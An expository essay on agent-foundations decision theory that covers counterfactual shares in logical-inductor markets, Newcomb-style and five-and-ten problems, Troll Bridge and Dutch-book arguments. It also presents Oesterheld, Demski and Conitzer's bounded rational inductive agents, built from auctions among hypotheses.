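Demski tries the idea on a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. The small box holds 1. The large box holds 10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if the predictor expects it to take both ("two-boxing"). A one-boxer therefore gets 10 and a two-boxer gets 1.

Let P be the market's probability that the agent will one-box. Two traders hold different views of the problem:

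| Trader | Forecast for one-boxing | Forecast for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 10P | 1 + 10P |
| Logical | 10 | 1 |

The physical trader treats the contents of the large box as already fixed, so taking the small box as well always adds 1. The logical trader expects the contents to match the choice.

Suppose the physical trader has most of the money. When the market is nearly sure that the agent will two-box, P is close to 0 and both traders forecast about 1 for two-boxing. When P is close to 1, both forecast about 10 for one-boxing. In each case they disagree only about the action the agent does not take, so neither gains an advantage from the result.

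They disagree about the action taken only when that action is hard to predict. It can be hard to predict if the agent expects to learn something from one-boxing that makes up for the missing 1. If P is 0.5, the prices are 5 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing. The logical trader buys one share on one-boxing and sells one on two-boxing. The agent one-boxes and gets 10, so the share on one-boxing rises from 5 to 10 and the logical trader gains 5.

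The physical trader now knows that the agent one-boxed and infers that the large box was full. By its reasoning, two-boxing would have brought 11. Because this trader dominates the market, the share on two-boxing rises from 6 to 11, and the logical trader loses the 5 it had gained. If the agent two-boxes instead, both prices fall by 5 and the gain and loss change places:

| What the agent does | Gain on one-boxing share | Gain on two-boxing share | Total | Total with refunded bets |
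|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, gets 10 | +5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Two-boxes, gets 1 | −5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |

The logical trader would gain 5 in every such round if bets were refunded, and would eventually take over the market. With counterfactual shares, it makes nothing from being right. If it had only sold the share on two-boxing, it would have lost 5 each time the agent one-boxed.

Demski left open whether the logical trader must lose money or could break even. In this calculation, it breaks even when it trades equal numbers of both shares. Each price is a fixed amount plus ten times the price of "the agent one-boxes", so trading either share is a bet on what the agent will do. A trader can profit only by predicting the choice better than the market does, and knowing how the predictor fills the boxes doesn't help.

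The share on the untaken action is therefore worth whatever the richest traders believe it is worth. In a later discussion, a reader suggested that the market might hold this price steady, in which case the logical trader would win on the action taken. Demski replied that a dominant physical trader would move the price. Demski had no proof that the physical hypothesis survives, but had tried and failed to show that it would lose out.

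Eisenstat once defended the physical belief as reasonable because the predictor might fill the large box only when the agent one-boxes as an experiment, and leave it empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. No experiment could rule this out. Demski agrees that an agent facing such a predictor cannot learn, but doubts that this justifies a learning rule under which the physical hypothesis prevails forever in the ordinary problem. An agent that follows this rule two-boxes whenever it isn't experimenting, and gets 1 when it could have got 10.

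### Scoring traders only on the action taken

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a market that produces a forecast for every action and leaves no unsettled shares behind. On each day it works as follows:

1. The algorithm gives every trader one possible action as an input, and each trader returns the orders it would place if the agent took that action.
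2. The algorithm finds prices that balance these orders. It repeats the process for every other action, which yields a separate list of prices for each.
3. The agent computes the expected utility of each action from that action's own list and takes the best.
4. When the algorithm later works out the traders' budgets, it counts only the orders they placed for the action the agent took.

The prices listed each day for the action taken form a logical inductor for traders who know the agent's past actions. This scoring would also favour the logical trader in the repeated Newcomb problem. When P is 0.5, the logical trader forecasts 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. Whichever action the agent takes, the logical trader's forecast is correct and the physical trader's is off by 5.

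Orders for actions the agent doesn't take never count. In the five-and-ten problem, a rich trader can forecast 0.5 when its input is the 5 and 0.02 when its input is the 10. The agent takes the 5, the trader's account records an accurate forecast, and the trader can do the same the next day. Benson-Tilsen's scheme avoids dividing by a vanishing probability, but there is still no evidence to support a forecast for the 10. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural baseline and says it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

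### A Dutch book against disagreement

Demski thinks that allowing almost any counterfactual belief is too permissive. The argument is a Dutch book against an agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation. Take the round where P is 0.5. Given that it one-boxes, the agent expects 10, but its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is 5. A bookie can then proceed in two steps:

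1. Before the decision, the bookie sells the agent a bet for 2. If the agent one-boxes, the bet pays its winnings minus 5, and otherwise it pays nothing. The agent values the bet at 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 2.5 and buys it.
2. At the moment of decision, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for 1. If the agent considers one-boxing, it now uses its counterfactual expectation, so the bet looks worth 5 − 5 = 0. If it considers two-boxing, the bet pays nothing. Either way, it prefers to sell.

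The agent has paid 2 and received 1, so it has lost 1 whatever it does with the boxes. The bookie needs to know only the agent's two expectations and its probability of one-boxing. The agent knows these too, and it learns nothing between the steps. Demski concludes that the two expectations ought to be equal, and Eisenstat came to agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, also argue that agents who follow causal decision theory voluntarily lose money. They give a scenario where a single choice brings an expected loss, and extend it to a Dutch book that unfolds over time.

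The bookie can exploit the agent only if the agent thinks it might one-box. *Dutch-Booking CDT* points out that the loss is proportional to the action's probability. If the probability of one-boxing were 0.01 and the two expectations stayed the same, the agent would value the bet at only 0.05 in advance, and the bookie could take no more than that. If the probability were 0, the agent would pay nothing for the bet, and its expectation conditional on one-boxing would be 0/0, so there would be no definite disagreement to exploit.

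Demski tries to make the argument work for actions with probability 0. Suppose some other method supplies the missing conditional expectation. The bookie could then pay the agent a little to accept the bet, and plan to charge it more for cancelling the bet later. But the agent takes its usual action, which voids the bet, so it has no reason to pay to cancel and the bookie loses the money it paid. Demski can show at most that the agent rates "one-box and pay to cancel the bet" above plain one-boxing. The agent does neither, so it loses nothing by this odd preference.

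The argument therefore does not rule out the false belief in the five-and-ten problem. An agent certain to take the 5 can believe that taking the 10 would bring 0.02, and no bookie can make it lose money because of that mistake.

A positive probability may not be enough either, because a logical inductor is allowed to lose a finite amount. Suppose the two expectations always differ by 5, and the action's probability on day *n* is 1/*n*². All the bets that bookies can ever sell on this difference are worth about 8.2 in total. If the probability is 1/*n* instead, the total grows without limit. Demski thinks the expectations will converge when the action's probability stays above some fixed level, and probably also when the probabilities only add up to infinity.

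Demski's main reply is that real agents rarely know for certain what they are about to do. A theory of choice should also give good advice to agents that do not already follow it, including those that sometimes act at random. One commenter objected that the loss is no longer certain if an action's probability comes only from forced exploration. The agent sells the bet back when it carries out its intended action, but the bet is void in that case anyway. The bet had value because exploration might override the agent's intention, and when that happens the agent may still hold the bet.

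In the discussion under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Kosoy questioned more generally why an agent should care that such a bookie could exploit it if its environment contains none. Demski accepted this as a weakness, but answered that Dutch-book arguments have often led to principles that seem right for other reasons. Kosoy's doubt is serious here because the agent that always takes the 5 loses half its possible income without meeting any bookie.

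### Troll Bridge

Even if counterfactual and conditional expectations must agree, dropping the new shares and using conditional expectations can go wrong, though it seems simplest. *Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to Eisenstat, describes a problem where this happens. An agent gets a utility of 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for wading through a stream instead. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

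In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes, and it follows these rules:

- If the probability that it crosses is 0, it crosses. If the probability that it doesn't cross is 0, it stays off the bridge. (This is a chicken rule.)
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays off the bridge if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A sound agent never triggers that rule, so it could cross safely. But it can reason as follows:

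1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing brings −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Its expectations follow proofs, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream. It cannot have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10.

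By Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S. Here S is "crossing brings −10". The agent's logic therefore proves S, and the agent never crosses. As with spurious proofs, S is true only because the agent acts on it.

The agent would refuse to cross even if the penalty for the explosion were only 0.000001, because the same proof would go through. It would give up 10 to avoid that penalty, so it is not weighing a risk. According to *Troll Bridge*, if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings, an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores might cross for a long time, reliably getting 10, and then discover the proof and stop. The proof makes shares in "the agent crosses and gets 10" worthless, so the ratio formula gives −10 for crossing, whatever happened on earlier days.

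One reader of the essay thought the agent's reasoning was sound, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, such a proof would show that its logic was inconsistent, and the troll punishes inconsistency. The reply compared this to chess, where a player who wants to know what a move would lead to must not assume that only a mad player would make it and that all the later moves will therefore be terrible. That assumption can be circular, since the player may be avoiding the move only because it looks mad, and their avoiding it may be all that makes it look mad.

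The proof need not apply to counterfactual expectations, because they don't have to change when something is proved about crossing. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for the stream. If there were a proof that crossing brings −10, the conditional expectation would drop, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because it expected more from crossing, the troll would do nothing, and the agent would get 10. Step 3 therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. Without a proof that crossing brings −10, the conditional expectation can stay at 10 too. The two expectations are then equal, as the Dutch book requires, and would differ only if such a proof existed. Demski wants a theory in which the two come to agree through learning, without one being computed from the other.

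A reader objected that if the agent's counterfactual beliefs come from some system of reasoning, the troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever that system is inconsistent. Any system that resembles ordinary logic closely enough would then support the same proof. Demski called this a serious concern and added that a bad initial distribution of wealth among the traders could make even the proposed agent refuse to cross.

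### Conditional bets as basic contracts

Demski considers two ways to get the desired expectations. One adds axioms to C(A|B) that would let the logical trader win in the repeated Newcomb problem while still permitting the agent to cross the bridge. The other returns to conditional bets but changes how the market builds them.

In logical induction, a trader builds a conditional contract from ordinary shares, so a proof that B implies A moves the contract's price to 1. Demski proposes a basic contract that cannot be broken down into other shares. It pays if A and B both hold and returns the stake if B fails. A proof would no longer fix this contract's price. Traders could still use the proof to decide how to bet, but they would win only if the agent took action B and result A followed.

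If they worked, such contracts would solve both of Demski's problems. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the logical trader would gain 5 per round, as shown in the last column of the table above. On the bridge, a trader who trusted the proof and bet on −10 would lose each time the agent crossed safely.

But the refund also brings back the trap in the five-and-ten problem, because the rich trader can again repeat its false forecast without losing money. Demski expects that the agent would still need a chicken rule. The contract also departs from the usual theory of conditional probability. Philosophers who reject the ratio formula as a definition generally still accept its answer when the denominator isn't 0, but the price of Demski's contract could differ from that answer even then.

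Demski had not built the contract in 2021. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat thought someone might have worked out something similar for logical induction, but could not quickly reconstruct it. Demski later suggested binding together the two parts of an ordinary conditional bet (the bet on "A and B" and the hedge against B failing) so that traders could not trade them separately, but admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack". When readers asked about the state of the project, one of them offered a theory of counterfactuals that had no account of learning. The discussion produced no finished contract.

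Other work has built markets that set prices under impossible suppositions. *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* gives each supposition A its own list of prices. A trader who bets against a statement priced at 0.3 under A gains 0.3 in worlds where it is false under A and loses 0.7 in worlds where it is true under A. The bet therefore has a value in every world, whether or not A is true. The approach uses the length of proofs to determine what would follow from A, and Troll Bridge was invented as a counterexample to theories of that kind.

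Demski's *Market Logic I* (2025) comes closer to describing a market where basic conditional contracts could exist. Ordinary logical induction lets traders bet on every combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not", which builds classical logic into the prices. *Market Logic I* starts without any logic and lets traders exchange goods that never have to settle. A trader gains only by predicting how prices will change. The essay does not define a conditional contract, but it begins to study which contracts a market could safely offer, and *Market Logic II* continues that study.

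In one of its examples, Alice and Bob trade a good whose value nobody can check, but which can never be worth more than a dollar. Alice has 70 cents to spend on the good, and Bob has 30 cents to bet against it. The price settles at 70 cents, which is Alice's share of the money. Bob gains 20 cents from Alice if the price later falls to 50 cents, but neither gains anything if the price stays where it is. *Market Logic I* notes that a rich enough trader can fix a price from inside the market, with the same effect as evidence from outside. A rich trader's false forecast could therefore have the same effect on the price of a share on an untaken action as a true report.

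### Asking a person

A share on an untaken action would settle properly if someone could report what would have happened had the agent taken it. An agent on its own cannot get such a report, but Demski suggests that a human supervisor could provide one. Demski was looking for a way to apply Eisenstat's result on when an agent would want its successors to decide as it does, and that result requires feedback on counterfactuals.

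In the five-and-ten problem, a single report could correct the agent's false belief about the 10. Suppose the correctors have bought 100 shares on the 10 at 0.02 each, and the agent has taken the 5. The supervisor then reports that the 10 would have brought 1. The shares, bought for 2 in total, are now worth 100, so the correctors gain 98 and the rich trader loses its whole fortune. The agent has learned about the 10 without taking it. Such reports would be even more valuable if the untaken action were a trap, since a supervisor who knows that a button destroys the world can report this before the agent presses it.

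People cannot comment on every option in every decision, so Demski proposes that they concentrate on forecasts that look badly wrong. This would catch a forecast of 0.02 for the 10, but it might miss one of 0.49, which also makes the agent take the 5. People are also poor at expressing their judgements as numerical rewards, and worse at estimating total utility, because that requires foreseeing everything that follows from an action. Demski considers letting them give upper and lower bounds that they tighten over time, or approve or disapprove of actions. Approval is easier to give, but it leaves less room for the agent's own planning. Demski also considers modelling the supervisor as a logical inductor, whose early reports may be badly wrong as long as they improve. All of these proposals assume that nobody, including the agent, has corrupted the feedback.

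Even an honest supervisor may have to answer a question that observation cannot settle. After the agent one-boxes in the repeated Newcomb problem, the supervisor has to report what two-boxing would have earned. A supervisor who takes the contents of the box as fixed will report 11, and the physical trader will keep its money. A supervisor who thinks the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing will report 1, and the logical trader will win.

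## Judging advice by its results

Forced exploration and counterfactual shares both improve forecasts for options the agent does not take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use such forecasts and sets a standard for choices instead of beliefs. Roughly, an agent meets the standard if it keeps testing any advice whose predicted reward is higher than the agent expects to earn, and rejects only advice that has earned less than predicted.

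Each day, the agent chooses one option from a finite list and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes, so there is no fact about what reward another option would have given. The agent tries to maximize that day's reward, regardless of how its choice affects later decisions.

### Promises and records

On day *n* the agent makes a choice and an estimate, eₙ, of the reward rₙ it will receive. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended choice and a promised reward, pₙ, for following it. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compared this to a chess beginner getting advice from ten people in the room, one of whom might recommend a knight move and put the chance of winning at 60 per cent. The standard applies to a chosen set of hypotheses, such as all programs that finish within some time limit.

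The first requirement concerns the agent's own estimates. Its total overestimation by day *n* is:

(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (eₙ − rₙ)

The agent does not overestimate if this total divided by *n* is at most 0 in the limit, meaning that for every ε above 0, the average stays at or below ε from some day on. This condition allows underestimates.

The second requirement concerns the hypotheses, and it takes four definitions:

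- The agent rejects a hypothesis on day *n* if the hypothesis promises more than the agent estimates, so that pₙ > eₙ.
- A test set for a hypothesis is a set of days on which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended.
- The record of the hypothesis on day *n* is the sum of rₘ − pₘ over all days *m* in the test set up to day *n*.
- The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects it on only finitely many days, or if the record, read on the days of rejection, tends to minus infinity.

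An agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set is a bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

Suppose a hypothesis promises 0.9 on each of ten test days and the agent gets 0.7 each time, so the record is −2. The agent still cannot reject the hypothesis forever, because the record has to keep falling, and it can fall only through further tests. The agent must therefore test the bad advice infinitely often, though it can do so less and less often.

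### The five-and-ten problem again

In Garrabrant's problem, taking the 5 gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the 10 gives a reward of 1. Each test of the hypothesis "take the 10, expect 1" adds 1 − 1 = 0 to its record, so the record is 0 on every test set, including an empty one. A BRIA can therefore reject this hypothesis on only finitely many days. On all other days, its estimate must be 1.

The agent then has to earn what it estimates. If it takes the 5 on a share *s* of days, it earns 1 − 0.5*s* a day on average, which is 0.5*s* less than its daily estimate of 1. So *s* must tend to 0, and the agent takes the 10 with a limiting frequency of 1.

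| What the agent does | Its estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the 5 | 0.5 | Rejects "take the 10, expect 1" every day without a single failed test |
| Always takes the 5 | 1 | Overestimates by 0.5 a day |
| Takes the 5 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, otherwise the 10 | 1 | Meets the criterion |

The agent in the last row takes the 5 on 20 of the first million days, so its average overestimation by then is 0.00001. The agent covers every hypothesis because none can promise more than 1.

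Unlike an agent that consults a logical inductor, a BRIA makes only one estimate a day, for the option it takes. While it takes the 5, it therefore has no belief about the 10 that could be false. Pessimistic hypotheses such as "take the 10, expect 0.02" have no influence, because the agent never needs to consider a promise that low. But the set of hypotheses must contain one that makes an accurate promise about the 10. If it contained only pessimistic ones, an agent that always took the 5 would meet the criterion. The set of all programs that run within a reasonable time limit includes the accurate hypothesis.

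### Why advice needs a promise

A simpler rule is to follow whichever advice has brought the highest rewards. Psychologists call this kind of rule the law of effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that it goes wrong if the agent tests different advice on different days.

Suppose the agent picks a number from a list each day and receives that number as its reward. On poor days the list is 0.2 and 0.4, and on rich days it is 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always picks the highest number. The other picks the lowest number above 0.5, if there is one, and otherwise the highest. If the agent happens to test the first policy on poor days and the second on rich days, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the second looks better even though it is the worse policy.

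Promises remove this bias. The first policy can promise 0.4 on poor days and 0.9 on rich days, and it keeps its promise whenever the agent tests it, so a BRIA's estimate on rich days must rise to 0.9.

Testing the two policies on alternate days would work in this example but not in general, since rewards might depend on whether the day is odd or even. Any fixed timetable of tests is biased for some sequence of decisions. Choosing the test days at random, as in a medical trial, would remove the bias, but only if the rewards cannot depend on the random choice.

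### Decision auctions

Promises are easy to make, so a learner also needs a way to penalize false ones, such as a decision auction. Suppose a firm must choose between plans A and B. It auctions one share in each plan, carries out the plan whose share sells for more, and refunds the buyer of the other share. Later it pays the remaining shareholder according to how well the plan went. Anyone who bids more than the plan is worth loses money, and anyone who bids much less is likely to be outbid.

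The firm refunds the bet on the plan it does not carry out, just as a conditional contract on an untaken action nets to zero. The refund causes fewer problems here because the auction has buyers but no sellers. Pessimists can decline to bid but cannot push the price down, so the most optimistic bidder sets it. The firm gets a good plan if that bidder is right. Otherwise, the bidder loses money and the firm learns something about the bidder.

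In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer arrived at a similar arrangement by asking how a firm should pay an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. The payment can depend on what happens after the firm follows the recommendation, but not on what would have happened under another action. Paying for accurate predictions tempts the expert to recommend whichever action has the most predictable result. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain outcome. Under the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, an honest forecast earns 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

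Selling the expert shares in the project avoids this problem. The expert then wants the project to succeed, and the price at which the expert stops buying shows how much a share is worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment scheme that never encourages a bad recommendation can give the expert a positive reason to be honest only about which action is best and what utility to expect from it. A BRIA's hypotheses supply the same two things. With several experts, the scheme must also prevent short selling, since an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

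### Building the agent with an auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by running an auction among hypotheses every day. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at 0. On day *n*:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or everything in its account if that is less.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
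4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance, which for hypothesis number *i* might be 1/(*n* × *i*²).

The next table follows three hypotheses through the five-and-ten problem, starting from arbitrary accounts and leaving out the allowance.

| Day | "Take the 5, expect 0.5" | "Take the 5, expect 1" | "Take the 10, expect 1" | Agent's choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | has 0.8, bids 0.5 | has 0.7, bids 0.7 | has 0.6, bids 0.6 | the 5 | 0.5 |
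| 2 | has 0.8, bids 0.5 | has 0.5, bids 0.5 | has 0.6, bids 0.6 | the 10 | 1 |
| 3 | has 0.8, bids 0.5 | has 0.5, bids 0.5 | has 1, bids 1 | the 10 | 1 |

The second hypothesis wins on the first day, pays 0.7 and gets back 0.5. The third wins on the second day, pays 0.6 and gets back 1. From then on it pays 1 and gets back 1 every day, so it loses no money and the agent keeps taking the 10.

Starting with a lot of money does not let a pessimistic hypothesis control the agent for long in this auction. Suppose "take the 5, expect 0.5" starts with 98, like the rich trader in Garrabrant's market. It still bids only 0.5, so any hypothesis that bids 0.6 on the 10 outbids it. A hypothesis with 98 could keep the agent taking the 5 for a while by promising 1 and winning every tie, but it would lose 0.5 a day and run out of money in less than 200 days.

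Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to an unlimited total over time, but the average amount the auction pays out per day must tend to 0. If hypothesis *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) on day *n*, all the hypotheses together receive about 1.64/*n* that day and about 23.7 in total over the first million days.

The second condition limits overestimation. When the agent overestimates, the winning hypothesis pays more than it gets back, and the difference comes out of its account. Accounts never go below 0, so total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance. After a million days, the agent has therefore overestimated by at most 0.000024 a day on average. If the agent's estimate had been 1 throughout, it could have taken the 5 on at most 47 of those days, while the exploring agent with a threshold of 0.01 would take it on about 10,000.

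The first condition ensures coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis cannot afford to bid its full promise, which means its account holds less than 1. If this happens infinitely often, the hypothesis has lost nearly all of an unlimited allowance. It can lose money only by winning auctions and then delivering less than it bid, so its record must tend to minus infinity.

The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes time proportional to some function *g*(*n*), the agent needs *g*(*n*) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes, because it starts with a few hypotheses and gradually admits more. Logical induction takes far longer, and Filan recalled its running time as doubly exponential. Oesterheld explained that a logical inductor has to search for prices that balance all the traders' orders, while the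 auction only has to find the highest bid.

The extra factor cannot be removed entirely. If an agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice each day, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never do what this hypothesis recommended, so it could never test the hypothesis. Whenever the agent had at least two options and an estimate below 1, it would reject the hypothesis without evidence.

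### Guaranteed and unpredictable payoffs

The argument about the 10 extends to any option with a guaranteed payoff. Suppose on each day n the agent can quickly identify an option that pays at least Lₙ if taken, and can quickly compute Lₙ. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₙ never has a negative record. So Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that if a BRIA covers all efficiently computable hypotheses, its average earnings are, in the limit, at least the average guarantee. In particular, nobody can keep extracting money from it if it can always walk away.

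The same argument settles the repeated Newcomb problem from the previous section, where taking one box brings 10 and taking both brings 1. (Dividing by 11 puts every promise between 0 and 1.) An agent that follows the hypothesis "take one box, expect 10" always receives the promised 10. The hypothesis "take both, expect 11" matches the physical trader's view when the large box seems sure to be full. Each time the agent tests it, the agent receives only 1, because the perfect predictor foresees the test. The logical trader could not profit from being right with counterfactual shares, but in the auction the corresponding hypothesis, "take one box, expect 10", comes to determine what the agent does.

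This depends on the predictor predicting tests as well as habits. In Garrabrant's problem with the predicted 5, the market predicts only habits. While the agent habitually takes the 5 and earns 0.105, the advice "take the 10, expect 0.108" proves accurate in tests, so the agent's estimate has to rise above what the habit earns. Once the agent habitually takes the 10 and earns 0.010, the advice "take the 5, expect 0.105" earns only 0.005 per test, so the agent can keep rejecting it. The criterion therefore rules out the habit of taking the 5 but permits the worse habit of taking the 10, as forced exploration does.

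A second theorem covers payoffs that the agent cannot predict. Suppose one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6. Bayesian decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, taking the 0.6 seems reasonable.

A BRIA learns to do this over a sequence of such choices. On day *n* it can take either the 2ⁿth binary digit of π or a sure payment *x*, which varies from day to day. Two hypotheses are enough to show why:

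- "Take the sure payment, expect *x*" always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must come to be at least *x*.
- "Take the digit, expect 0.49" gets 0.5 on average. Its record rises by about 0.01 per test, so the estimate must also come to be at least 0.49.

Replacing 0.49 with numbers ever closer to 0.5 raises the second limit to 0.5. The agent then has to earn the larger of *x* and 0.5 on average, which requires almost always taking the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and the payment when *x* is above it. The promise has to be slightly below 0.5 because, with a promise of exactly 0.5, the record would move up and down at random, and the agent could reject the hypothesis whenever the record reached a new low.

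The theorem requires that no program with the agent's computing power can pick out days on which the digits have a different average. The agent decides when to test, so if it could predict the digits, it could test the second hypothesis only on days when the digit was 0. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for truly random payoffs and for a stricter definition of computational randomness.

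A hypothesis can also specialise in one rare kind of decision, bidding on that kind and promising 0 the rest of the time. Oesterheld told Filan that this makes BRIAs resemble logical inductors, whose traders can bet on digits of π and ignore everything else.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Theories of learning usually assume that every option has a payoff each day, whether or not the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues leave the payoffs of untaken options undefined, and illustrate why with a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between a safe option that pays 0.5 and a risky option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem, and 0 otherwise.

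An agent that knows all logical facts and always takes the better option cannot exist here. If it knew that it would take the safe option, it would also know that the risky option was worth 1, so it would take the risky one instead. If it knew that it would take the risky option, it would also know that the risky option was worth 0, so it would take the safe one.

A BRIA avoids this difficulty. The advice "take the safe option, expect 0.5" always yields the 0.5 it predicts, while "take the risky option, expect 1" yields 0 every time the agent tests it. The agent therefore takes the safe option with a limiting frequency of 1. The risky option would yield 1 whenever the agent takes the safe one, but this rule never affects a reward that the agent receives.

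That rule does matter for regret, the most common standard for learners of this kind. In this literature, regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by following the best single adviser throughout, with every option's daily payoff held fixed. Appel and Kosoy use the word for a different comparison. A learner succeeds if its average regret tends to 0. If one of the ten people advising the chess player is a grandmaster, for example, the player should learn to do at least as well as the grandmaster. Oesterheld told Filan that this was a compelling standard and that too few people in the agent foundations community knew about it.

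In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, no deterministic agent can succeed by this standard. An agent that takes the safe option on a share *s* of days earns 0.5*s* a day on average. Always taking the safe option would have earned 0.5, and always taking the risky option, with the payoffs held fixed, would have earned *s*. Regret is smallest, at 0.25, when *s* is one half, and the agent then earns 0.25. The BRIA earns twice as much, 0.5, but its regret is also 0.5.

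Regret can still tend to 0 if the agent tosses a coin that its environment cannot predict. Suppose the agent takes each option with probability 0.5, and the environment can only run the agent's program with different coin tosses. Both options are then worth 0.5 on average, so the agent has nothing to regret. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can nearly always randomise like this. To predict such an agent, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of the machine and any random input, such as a video stream. But they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on randomisation, and they can imagine agents without an independent source of randomness.

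Their stronger objection is that low regret can require low rewards, even when independent randomness is available. They give a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent chooses between two options, taking the first with probability *p*. The first pays 0.25 + 0.5*p*, and the second pays 0.25*p* more than the first.

| *p* | First option pays | Second option pays | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
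| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent gets the most reward by always taking the first option, but it has no regret only if it always takes the second, which cuts its reward to a third. If the second option gave the same reward as the first, regret would be 0 whatever the agent did, so the no-regret standard would not favour taking the first option, even though doing so raises the reward from both. A BRIA that chooses deterministically learns to take the first option, because following the advice "take the first, expect 0.75" always yields the promised reward.

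Defenders of causal decision theory may reply that taking the second option is rational here, just as they recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge the controversy, and their argument will persuade mainly those who judge a way of choosing by the rewards it earns. On such problems, BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory, but they do not calculate conditional probabilities and so never have to divide by the probability of an untaken action. Oesterheld and colleagues also conjecture that a logical inductor combined with randomised choices could be used to build a BRIA.

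### Two BRIAs in a game

When two BRIAs play a game repeatedly, each one's reward depends on what the other has learned to do. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, mutual cooperation brings each player 2, a lone defector gets 3, and a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that even BRIAs with very simple hypotheses each earn at least this guaranteed amount in the limit. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts, such as mutual cooperation, some pair of BRIAs settles into a pattern arbitrarily close to it.

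Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems. In the usual ones, players cooperate today because they care about what the other will do tomorrow. BRIAs care only about the current round, so they must cooperate for a different reason, which the proof gives. Suppose both players set their estimates at 1.5 and cooperate in most rounds. In rare rounds that they coordinate, one player tests advice while the other defects. A player who tests "Defect, expect 3" then earns only 1, so the advice's record falls by 2 per test and the player can keep rejecting it. Following the same advice in an ordinary round, when the other player cooperates, would have earned 3.

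The criterion allows this because it does not require test days to resemble other days. Even the advice "cooperate, expect 2" gets a bad record, because the player tests it only on days when the other player defects. The players are better off for rejecting the advice to defect, but they reject it on unrepresentative evidence. An agent can meet a standard that does without beliefs about untaken actions and still misjudge what an action usually leads to.

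The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. According to Oesterheld, a BRIA playing against an exact copy of itself would learn to cooperate, because its copy defects whenever it does. If the two agents differ, a hypothesis might defect on days when its counterpart does not, for example by basing its choice on a random number or the colour of a pixel on the wall, and cooperation can break down. In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, but their hypotheses were fairly simple and did not try to coordinate with the other player's. Oesterheld told Filan that it was still unclear whether cooperation could arise unless the two auctions were carefully matched.

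### Plans that take more than one day

A BRIA would take a box with a high reward today even if doing so lowered all rewards for the next thousand days. If its decisions fall into separate episodes, the agent can avoid this by treating the plan for a whole episode as a single choice. Otherwise, hypotheses could promise the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and the auction could pay the winner gradually as the rewards arrive. Oesterheld thought this would probably work, but noted that a hypothesis with a good hundred-day plan would have to promise less from the start, because a bad hypothesis might outbid it on day fifty and ruin the plan.

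*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, an essay based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, considers letting a bidder buy a whole sequence of actions. The auction then needs a rule for when another bidder wants to take over partway through. If the owner may refuse to sell, a bidder that starts out rich can buy long sequences cheaply and use the steady income to keep others out. Initial wealth then matters again, as it does in Garrabrant's market.

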